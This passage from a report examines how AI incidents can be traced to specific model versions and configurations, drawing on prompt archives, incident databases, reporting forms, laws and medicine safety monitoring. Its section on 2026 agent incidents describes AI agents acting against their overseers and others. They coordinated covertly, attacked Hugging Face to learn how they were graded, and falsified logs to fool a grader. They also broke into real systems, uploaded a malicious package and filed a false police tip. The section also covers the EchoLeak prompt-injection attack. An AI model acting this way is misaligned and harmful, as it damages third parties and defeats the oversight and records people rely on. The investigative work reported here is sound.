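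Asking a chatbot for its system prompt is no substitute for a published one. In July 2025 a subscriber to Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, asked for its prompt, and Grok replied that it could not show it. Willison first reported this as deliberate concealment. He then added that a display bug might be hiding text from the prompt. Another user had extracted a prompt, but Willison noted that it might belong to ordinary Grok 4 and that Heavy could have found it through a search. He concluded that it was impossible to tell.

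Anthropic's archive is instead a page of prompts for its Claude chat products, arranged by model and date. Willison (2026) dated the archive back to July 2024 and called Anthropic the only major lab to publish such prompts. However, xAI's repository was also public. The Future of Life Institute found that, as of November 2025, Google had published no such prompts for its leading models.

The archive includes changes made between model releases. Ezell and colleagues quote one from September 2024 that told Claude 3.5 Sonnet not to call news from after its training cutoff "unverified or rumors". Anthropic published the new wording without explaining it, so they could only guess that such answers had probably confused people. If the model had given a misleading answer about the news that August, an investigator could still use the entry to form a hypothesis and test it by running the old and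 new prompts on the same snapshot, for as long as Anthropic offers it.

The archive is no better than xAI's repository for establishing the exact minute a prompt went live. Its entries have dates but no times, and they don't show whether every user got the new text at once. The archive also covers only the chat products, so it doesn't include the Claude Code prompt whose length limit lowered Claude's scores in April 2026. Willison had Claude Code convert the archive into a repository with "fake git commit dates", which made the versions easy to compare. The conversion also shows that whoever creates such a history can choose its dates, so a dated series of prompts is only as reliable as the publisher's account of when each one went live.

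## What incident databases and report forms record

Changelogs and prompt archives show only what the company changed. To learn what went wrong and who was affected, outsiders rely mostly on public incident databases. Governments are also starting to require companies to report incidents. To connect an incident to a change, an investigator needs information in the incident report that helps identify the configuration.

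*AI Incidents*, written by Dixon and Frase (2025) for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, examined four databases: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC). It found that the databases mostly record high-level information, such as the names of AI systems and of the organizations that deployed them, and less often include details of the model, its evaluation and its training data.

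### Where the entries come from

Editors of the AI Incident Database decide whether a submitted event qualifies and group reports of the same event under one numbered incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) counted more than 750 incidents, supported by more than 3,000 reports. The database also hosts sets of labels for the incidents. One set, from CSET, describes the harm. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, describes what the system was for, what technology it used and why it failed. At the time, 214 incidents had CSET labels and 188 had Goals, Methods, and Failures labels, so most had no structured description of the technology.

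The OECD's monitor finds incidents in news stories as they appear. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) explains that the monitor uses reputable outlets selected by a ranking of website traffic. The paper's summary of the monitor's 27 criteria includes the type of harm, the industry, the country and a link to the article, but not the model version. The OECD also planned to let people submit incidents directly.

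AIAAIC also works from public reports and accepts submissions. Its definition of an incident includes only events that become public. AVID collects examples of how AI systems fail, mainly for auditors, developers and policymakers. It is modeled on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which gives each known software security flaw a shared identifier.

A database that depends on the press can record only what journalists find out. In the Harbor 3 case, a reporter would probably learn the product, the date and the text on the screen, which is what the daughter knew. Entry titles in the AI Incident Database often identify systems at this level of detail, as in "Gender Biases in Google Translate", which Paeth and colleagues cite. Google Translate's models change, so a reader of that title would need at least a date to work out which model was involved.

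Dates can be uncertain too. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues could not tell when the faulty parts of that algorithm had come into use. They add that an incident lasting months may involve several versions of a system.

Paeth and colleagues give model weights and system configuration as examples of facts that may be unavailable or unattainable. A fact is unavailable when the editors can't get it, though someone else may have it. It is unattainable when nobody can recover it, for instance because the logs are incomplete or destroyed. The checkpoint that answered Adam Raine in April 2025 is unavailable to outsiders. It would be unattainable if OpenAI kept no record of which accounts were in its A/B test. A legal duty to report can help with unavailable facts but not with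 unattainable ones.

The editors handle uncertainty mainly by labeling it. In the Goals, Methods, and Failures set, annotators mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and attach the passage from the report that supports it. Later editors can change "potential" to "known" if better evidence appears.

Companies could fill many of the gaps, but few contribute. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), the database's founder writes that he expected companies and governments to share their own incident data, but that after eight years this has not happened as he hoped. He blames liability, because a plaintiff must establish harm to win damages, and a company that documents harm carefully may have to hand those documents to the people suing it. Many companies do collect complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes under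 names that carry less legal risk.

This explanation fits the incentives, though McGregor offers no data on how many companies keep such records. Some evidence suggests that the technical information exists. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI companies and found that many mention logs of prompts and infrastructure changes.

### Repeated failures and the "variant"

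A chatbot with millions of users can make the same mistake thousands of times, which is too many for editors to give each occurrence its own entry. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) therefore proposes the incident "variant", which has the same causative factors as a known incident, produces similar harms and involves the same AI systems. Editors can file a variant under the first incident without repeating the full analysis.

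The proposed identifier gives each variant its own number, in the form NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT#, where the namespace is the organization that assigns the numbers. If the Harbor case were incident 2000 in the AI Incident Database, the third similar report would be AIID:2000.3. The namespace would let several countries run their own databases without confusing their numbers.

To call two events variants, an editor has to know that they had the same cause and involved the same system, and press reports seldom establish either. Two pieces of bad drug advice from Harbor 3 look alike in the news even if one came from an old checkpoint and the other from a broken safety filter, so an editor who goes by the product name will file them together.

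Grouping reports as variants of one incident can hide a difference between model versions. In the earlier example, Harbor's new checkpoint drew ten times as many reports per conversation as the old one. If those reports were filed as 12 variants of one incident, an analyst would see only an overall rate about 30% above the old checkpoint's. Grouping saves editors time, but it avoids this loss only if each variant keeps its own date and version, so that an analyst can later separate the reports again.

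### What the report forms include

A standard form can collect details that a news story leaves out. The OECD published one of the most influential designs in March 2025. Perset and colleagues gathered 88 possible criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and an international portal for product recalls, and reduced them to 29. Seven are mandatory: title, description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm.

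The system's name and version share one optional field, and the date and the developer's name are also optional. The daughter's report could therefore meet every requirement without identifying Harbor 3 or its configuration, although she would probably name Harbor 3 in the title. The OECD allows others who adopt the framework to make more fields mandatory.

The table compares this framework with three other designs: CSET's proposed components, the European Commission's draft template for high-risk AI systems and the July 2026 template by Sidhu and colleagues. For CSET, "required" means the component is in the full set Dixon and Frase propose for mandatory reporting. The Commission's column follows the description by Sidhu and colleagues, which does not specify which fields are compulsory. A dash means the design, or the description in the case of the Commission's template, includes no such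 field.

| Information | OECD | CSET | Commission draft | Sidhu and colleagues | Can it separate two configurations of one snapshot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System or model name | Optional | Required, through system and model cards | Included: EU database ID, serial or batch number | Required | No |
| Version | Optional | Only through the cards | Included: software and firmware versions | Required | Only if the number changes with the prompt, tools and settings |
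| Deployment details | Optional: autonomy, interaction of several AI systems | Required: system card, existing safeguards | – | Optional: autonomy, tools, safeguards | Sometimes |
| Date of incident | Optional | Required: start and end, if applicable | Included: start, end and detection | Required, but "unknown" is allowed | Only with a dated history of changes |
| Supporting material | Required | – | – | – | Yes, if it includes the right logs |
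| Steps to reproduce | Optional | – | – | – | Sometimes |
| Suspected cause | Required in broad categories | Required | Included | Required | Rarely |
| Amount of use | Optional, in broad classes | – | – | – | No |

The fields in the Commission's column probably come from its draft template for high-risk systems. Sidhu and colleagues, the source for the column, cite the Commission's template for general-purpose models, but the EU database is for high-risk systems. The Commission issued the general-purpose template on November 4, 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, providers can use it to show that they have met their separate duty to report serious incidents.

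A version number is the most obvious way to identify a system, but its usefulness depends on what the company counts as a new version. Claude Code's version number would have been a useful clue to the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning in 2026, but it would not have distinguished sessions that triggered the bug from those that didn't. If a company changes a chatbot's system prompt without changing the model's name, the version field may contain only "Harbor 3", which doesn't identify the prompt in use.

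Under CSET's design for mandatory reporting, companies would instead submit a system card, a model card and a datasheet describing the training data. Dixon and Frase compare these documents to nutrition labels. They are poorly suited to tracing a single incident because, like a label that describes every package of a food, they don't distinguish one case from another. Two users of the same snapshot with different system prompts would be covered by the same model card. A system card would help little more if it described only the product at launch.

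Dixon and Frase also recommend an independent agency, similar to the US National Transportation Safety Board, to investigate significant incidents and find information that was not evident at the time of the report. A sparse initial report would then be less of a problem, as long as it contained enough detail for the agency to request the right logs.

The template by Sidhu and colleagues comes closest to recording the configuration. It has required fields for the model name, model version and intended use, and an optional one for "deployment configuration". The instructions for that field cover the system's autonomy and its connections to tools and other software, but not the system prompt, the sampling settings or the serving stack. A reporter could therefore fill it in properly and still leave out every cause of Anthropic's faults in 2025.

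The template also lets reporters tick "known", "estimated" or "unknown" for dates and the number of people affected, but the required field for model version has no such boxes. A user who has seen only a product name has to guess the version, repeat the product name or leave the field empty, and an analyst may later mistake the guess for a fact.

In the same paper, Sidhu and colleagues set a much higher standard for company logs, which should include the inputs, outputs, version identifiers, configuration parameters and other details of each run, along with a complete, time-stamped history of updates to models, safety layers and tools. A company that kept such logs could usually identify the configuration behind a report. But the template has no field for a request number or other key linking a report to the right log entry. Its incident ID only connects a first report with later reports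 about the same incident.

Two of the OECD's fields could help link an incident to a model version and configuration. Supporting material might include an exported conversation with exact times, or a log from the developer's software with a snapshot name. Steps to reproduce might include the full prompt and settings. But neither field has instructions to include these details, and a rare failure may not recur when someone follows the steps.

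Dates also need to be precise, because a report about Grok dated "July 8, 2025" could concern a reply from before or after xAI removed the faulty instructions that afternoon. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission's draft doesn't make clear how precise dates must be, or whether an incident ends when the company fixes the system or when the harm stops. The date of the fix is the useful one for tracing a release, and their own template defines the end date as the restoration of normal functioning.

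As far as the table shows, none of the four designs collects the exposure data needed to calculate a rate. Dixon and Frase define CSET's "exposed population size" as an estimate of the people who were adversely affected, so it doesn't supply that data. The OECD's "breadth of deployment" has classes ranging from a pilot project to widespread deployment across sectors or countries. Both Harbor checkpoints would probably belong in the top class, although one had handled 30 times as many conversations as the other.

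Sidhu and colleagues attribute the differences between forms to a lack of agreement about their purpose. A report can supply enough information for a causal analysis, or only flag an event for investigation. The second purpose is more realistic for members of the public. The daughter has no way to find out the temperature or numerical precision, so adding fields for them would not help her. Fields for the exact time and a conversation identifier would be useful because the company could use them to look up the other details. A form for companies can reasonably ask for those details too.

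### What companies must report by law

The European Union's AI Act has two reporting duties. Under the first, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
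- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Near misses do not count as serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues give the reporting deadlines as 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

This duty has applied since August 2, 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have not yet taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act to postpone them because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were running late. Under the new dates, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the classification and requirements for high-risk systems will apply from December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in one annex of the act, and from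 August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in another. The article on incident reports was not postponed, but the duty probably has little practical effect until the classification applies.

The European Commission (2025) released draft guidance in September 2025 to align EU incident reports with the OECD's framework where possible. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the Commission had not published the final version as of July 2026. The Commission could still add a field for the configuration to the report form.

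The second EU duty is more relevant to chatbots and has applied since August 2, 2025. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the law as requiring providers to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may ease the fear of liability that McGregor describes, although the facts in a report could still matter in a lawsuit.

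California's SB 53 has a different trigger, the "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

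The deception category includes incidents in which no one was hurt. Developers have 15 days to report to the California Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act, in its final amended form, uses California's definition of an incident. An earlier version set a threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version covers serious loss of control and deception even when harm is below that threshold.

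The internal bleeding after bad drug advice in the Harbor case fits none of California's four categories, so New York's law would not cover it either. In the EU it could count as serious harm to a person's health, and Harbor's provider would then have to report it if the model were in the systemic-risk category and the company knew of the case. People could still dispute whether the chatbot "indirectly" led to the bleeding, since the man might have taken the ibuprofen anyway.

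Reports under these laws will therefore not cover many chatbot incidents, leaving them to the public databases. A bill in the US Congress, H.R. 9333, could broaden coverage. McGregor describes it as an attempt to define the full range of AI incidents, from vulnerabilities to catastrophes, and to create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary measures. He advises governments to start with security incidents, for which they already have institutions and political support, and to add other harms later.

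### Matching incidents by intended use

Some of the people behind the AI Incident Database doubt that incidents should be matched by their underlying model. In *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) call matching by tool or vendor name the most obvious approach but "the least reliable". They prefer to match by intended use, meaning what someone wanted the system to do.

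They argue that AI incidents differ from software security flaws. A security flaw exists in a program even when nobody is exploiting it, so a catalog of flaws can warn everyone who runs that program. Many AI systems that cause harm have no such flaw. Training is meant to make a model reproduce the patterns in its data, so a hiring model trained on biased records reproduces the bias and does harm when an employer uses it to choose candidates. A text generator that invents a citation is producing plausible text, as its developers trained it to do.

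For a popular model, matching incidents by model name returns many from unrelated applications, most of which are irrelevant to any one user. It can also miss the most instructive precedent, which may involve another company's model. Configuration details are harder to use for matching because businesses often keep them confidential, though they may be willing to disclose what a system is for.

Trustible, a company that sells AI governance software, built a matching method on this idea. For each incident, a language model writes a short statement of the system's purpose, as someone might have written it before deployment. It does the same for each AI application in a customer's inventory. The software converts the statements into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compares the lists to find similar statements. For example, a company planning to offer code suggestions in a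 programming tool could find an incident in which another firm's assistant produced unlicensed code.

The method suits people deciding how to deploy a system. A hospital planning a chatbot for questions about medicines would learn more from the Harbor case than from a list of all its chosen model's failures, including failures on essays and legal research. It would learn about the danger of missing a patient's other medication even if it had never considered using Harbor. The exact checkpoint would matter little, because the hospital's own system will be different.

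Kornilova and colleagues present a case study but do not report how often the matches are correct. They acknowledge that the language model may misstate a system's purpose, and that finding no matches is weak evidence of safety because the database favors events that attracted media or academic attention. Kornilova works for Trustible, which sponsors the database, but the company did not sponsor the post.

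Intended use is the wrong way to group incidents when looking for a faulty release. In 2025, a server fault at Anthropic corrupted output in both ordinary prose and computer code. Sorting by purpose would have put a complaint about travel advice and a complaint about code in separate groups, each too small to attract attention. A list of incidents from many different uses is unhelpful to the hospital, but it gives an investigator evidence, because unrelated tasks that start failing at the same time suggest a shared cause.

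Grouping by purpose can also combine technically unrelated incidents. If Harbor and a competitor both gave bad advice about blood thinners, the two cases would match closely. Withdrawing Harbor's latest checkpoint would not change the competitor's answers, so an analyst who counted both cases would misjudge whether the withdrawal had worked.

The objection from Kornilova and colleagues is strongest against broad names such as "ChatGPT", which cover many models and many uses. A configuration identifier would specify the model but not the use, so a database that served both kinds of reader would need separate fields for configuration and intended use. Intended use is much easier to fill in, because a language model can infer a plausible purpose from a news story, but the story seldom contains any evidence of the checkpoint or system prompt.

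## Reconstructing the agent incidents of 2026

Incident reports from the public rarely identify a configuration. Tests that a developer runs on its own models should be much easier to reconstruct, because the developer chooses the model, writes the instructions and stores the logs. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had to reconstruct tests in which their agents acted on other organizations' real systems.

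| | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Claude in cybersecurity tests | Claude and the police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 11–13, 2026 | Four incidents, one of them in January 2026 | July 18, 2026 |
| When the company found its model's role | July 20, after an alert about its own servers | Three by July 30 and the fourth in August, by searching transcripts | September 28, in its test logs |
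| Models | An internal research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | An early checkpoint of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Haiku 4.5 |
| Main gap in the evidence | Outside investigators could not run the main model, and agents had falsified some log entries | Anthropic found no single cause in training | Anthropic withheld details of the cases in its report |

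### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they all had access to Artifactory, a store of software packages, and began using it as a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark graded their work. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

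Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until July 20. According to OpenAI, an alert about its own servers on July 19 led staff to files that the agents had stored on an outside service. The files contained Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, the company confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. Each company had part of the record, and they could match the parts only because both contained the same credentials, server address and storage account.

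OpenAI took longer to find every copy of the model. It reported that by July 23 it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but on July 29 it found and shut down another checkpoint from the family that had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI had first called the main model "pre-release", but on July 28 OpenAI (2026) explained that it was an internal prototype never intended for public release.

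An outsider could not identify either model's configuration from its name. Wijk and colleagues call the main model HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model", and OpenAI removed some details of its training and use from their report. GPT-5.6 Sol is available to customers, but in these tests it ran without classifiers and with reduced safeguards. A database entry that listed only "GPT-5.6 Sol" would therefore mislead readers about what customers had.

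### How good were the logs?

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check whether this set was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. But most of the transcripts had small gaps, so the set captured only a bit over 90% of the activity.

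The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues estimated the missing times and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. The order of events mattered because the agents moved quickly. By OpenAI's account, they went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

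The agents had also altered part of the evidence. They expected an automated grader to read their transcripts, so they developed a way to make the log show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts, more than 7% of the set, contained falsified entries. All the entries the investigators found were obvious small tests, such as a command that should have returned "REAL" but returned "SPOOFTEST". The investigators could not rule out more careful forgeries, which would be harder to find.

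The two published reports are hard to reconcile on whether tampering affected the logs. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The reports may describe different logs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not ask about the discrepancy.

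They also had too much text to read, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, which cost roughly $400,000 in API credits. The model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, including inventing differences between two sets of transcripts, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators found no case of it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed.

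The largest gap was that the investigators could not run the model, HPIM. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could not change one part of a prompt and see whether the agent still joined the attack. OpenAI still has the checkpoints in restricted storage, so someone could run that experiment later.

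### Causes outside HPIM's weights

OpenAI's test setup contributed to the attack in several ways. Some ExploitGym tasks seem to be impossible, because the specified flaw can't be used to break into the software. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

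After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when the model ran with the scaffolding and system prompt of a commercial product. This is strong evidence that the configuration mattered, but it is hard to use because OpenAI describes the experiment in two places without naming the model in either. It says the scaffolding was ChatGPT's in one description and that of Codex, its coding agent, in the other.

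Training contributed too. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind HPIM and found that it had sometimes rewarded the model for probing its surroundings in prohibited ways, and that the model did so more often as training went on. A model without that history might have given up on the impossible tasks.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Most of the evidence about what OpenAI could have foreseen predates the attack, but almost everything Wijk and colleagues examined dates from July 7 or later. OpenAI's own report is more useful here because it covers earlier events. According to that report, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet around May 26. On June 27, responders traced suspicious network traffic to ExploitGym agents, and the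 on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. It took that server offline, made fixes and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board, and it concedes that some of these signals could have led it to act sooner.

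### Claude in cybersecurity tests

On July 30, Anthropic reported that it had searched old transcripts from 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and had found three incidents in which Claude broke into the production systems of real organizations. Claude had been doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. Anthropic had told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes as a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment.

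The first search missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident, dating from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of a live connection, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. According to Anthropic, the wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Searching the transcripts for signs of internet access was better than relying on the tests' written instructions, because those described the tests as offline.

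Two of the four models, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 and an unnamed research model about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, were not products. The January incident involved the early checkpoint, so attributing it to the Opus 4.6 that customers used would identify the wrong weights. Anthropic has studied that incident less than the others, partly because it trained the checkpoint on a considerably different mix of tasks from its newer models.

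Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of the machines leaked credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database. Throughout the run, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation.

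Because Anthropic still had both the weights and the transcript, it could test this explanation by resampling. It restarted the model from a chosen point in the transcript, sometimes after editing what came before, and counted how often the model took the same action. Four results bear on the cause:

- When Anthropic showed Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own, the model judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, it had clearly done so about 1% of the time.
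- Just before the model committed to the upload, adding evidence of a real internet raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, the same as before.
- When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet, no rerun uploaded the package by the original route, although 22% looked for a simulated way to do it.
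- A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model in 90% of reruns if it was the last thing in the input, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

These experiments are limited because the reruns began partway through a run that had already gone wrong, and another Claude model had to invent some of the tool results. Even so, they changed Anthropic's explanation. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the exercise. In September, the company concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that Anthropic should not have inferred so much from what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. The July explanation relied on a transcript Anthropic already had, and the company needed reruns on the same checkpoint to find that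 the explanation was incomplete.

Anthropic searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning and did not find a single root cause. It believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But the misconfiguration was not necessary for this kind of behavior. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations during the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In both sets of tests, the model had internet access and ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

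The institute also reported the total number of runs, which is rare in incident reports. The unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. Dividing Anthropic's seven runs by the 141,006 it first reviewed would not give a comparable rate, because the reviewed runs covered many different tests and that review found only six of the seven.

### The false police tip

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented eyewitness account of a real unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the email notifying the police went to spam, and that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28. Anthropic told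 the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

The police had the text of the tip all that time, but a form entry doesn't show whether a model wrote it, or which one. Only someone with access to Anthropic's logs could have linked it to the model. The logs existed from the first day, so the delay was the time it took someone to find the entry. If Anthropic had deleted its test logs after 60 days, it might never have learned of the tip.

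Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar behavior in four categories. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins. It left out the organizations' names and some details of each case because the organizations had asked it to and because the information could expose weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but outsiders cannot check most of the cases against the affected organizations' own records. The police tip is an exception because the department spoke publicly about it.

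### Sorting the causes

Each of these explanations combines something about the model with something about the conditions it ran in. Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for separating them, with three types of cause:

- System factors are choices in development that stay the same wherever the agent runs, including its training data, training methods, system prompt and scaffolding.
- Contextual factors are the circumstances of a particular use: the task, the tools and the information available to the agent.
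- Cognitive errors are observable failures in what the agent does with its inputs. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

The framework matches each type to the records that could reveal it. The table applies the framework to Mythos 5's upload and to EchoLeak, Ezell and colleagues' case study. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could email hidden instructions that led Copilot to disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it.

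| Type of cause | Most useful records | Mythos 5's upload | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | System prompts, scaffolding logs, documentation, change logs | Cybersecurity safeguards were off; the source of the biased reasoning in training is unknown | Copilot's scaffolding neither caught the malicious input nor blocked the disclosure; its design is not public |
| Contextual factors | User prompts, outside information, details of the tools | The internet connection was live, contrary to the prompt; the prompt set no limits on targets | The attacker's email was in an inbox that Copilot could read; it is unclear which emails would have worked |
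| Cognitive errors | Reasoning traces, responses and actions | The model treated signs of the real internet as simulated, and often continued after noting that they might be real | Copilot either failed to recognize the instructions as malicious or recognized them and complied |

The record of Mythos 5's tools was essential because the prompt alone would have led a reader to conclude that the model was offline, while the addresses it reached showed otherwise. In the reruns, the model acted just as often when it had evidence that the internet was real. This suggests a failure in decision-making, since that evidence should have stopped a model that had only misunderstood its situation. However, the unambiguous statement did stop the original plan, so misunderstanding probably played some part. The distinction affects the remedy, because clearer labels on test environments would do little to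 stop a model that continues after reading them.

The Hugging Face attack fits the framework less neatly. A message from another agent counts as information, which is a contextual factor. But most of the agents writing those messages were running HPIM, so a tendency from its training could influence each agent through both its own weights and the others' messages. An investigator with only one transcript could easily blame the messages alone. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that system and contextual factors can overlap, and advise using whichever category best helps identify a fix.

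For EchoLeak, outsiders can't tell which of the two cognitive errors occurred. Ezell and colleagues list what an investigator would need: the email, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's outputs and reasoning, and a history of its defenses that includes Microsoft's fix. The flaw's CVE identifier, CVE-2025-32711, doesn't specify Copilot's model or the version of its scaffolding. Without that history of defenses, outsiders also can't tell whether Microsoft removed the underlying weakness or only blocked emails like the one the researchers sent.

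## Medicines: tracing harm to a product and a batch

The companies behind the agent incidents of 2026 could search their own logs, but someone harmed after using a chatbot usually has only the conversation and a rough idea of what went wrong afterwards. Patients and doctors have similarly limited information when a medicine may have caused harm, and regulators have spent decades learning to work from their reports. This is part of pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after they go on sale.

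Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend adverse event reporting for AI too. They argue that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm, so understanding actual harms becomes more important as more people use AI. They add that existing regulators might be able to act on such reports without new AI-specific powers.

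*Identifiability of Biologicals in Adverse Drug Reaction Reports* (Vermeer, Giezen and colleagues, 2019) lists several reasons why trials run before a medicine is sold miss adverse reactions. The trials enroll fairly few patients, who resemble one another and take few other medicines, and follow them for a limited time. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including at least one case.

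### What one report contains

An individual case safety report describes a suspected reaction in one patient. According to *Vigi4Eudra-score*, a report from everyday practice can enter EudraVigilance, the European Union's database, if it has an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. The reporter doesn't have to prove that the medicine caused the reaction. In the Harbor 3 case, the daughter's complaint would meet an equivalent standard for AI. But the medical minimum doesn't include the dose, the dates or the batch (or lot), which is the quantity of a medicine made in one production run.

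E2B(R3), the electronic format for case reports, has separate fields for those details. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards. Each medicine in a report has its own block, which must include the name as the reporter gave it and also records the medicine's role (suspected, interacting, or just taken at the same time). The block contains one or more dosage entries, each with fields for a start date, end date and batch number, though the batch number is not mandatory. Other fields show whether the doctor stopped the medicine and whether the reaction came back when the patient took it again.

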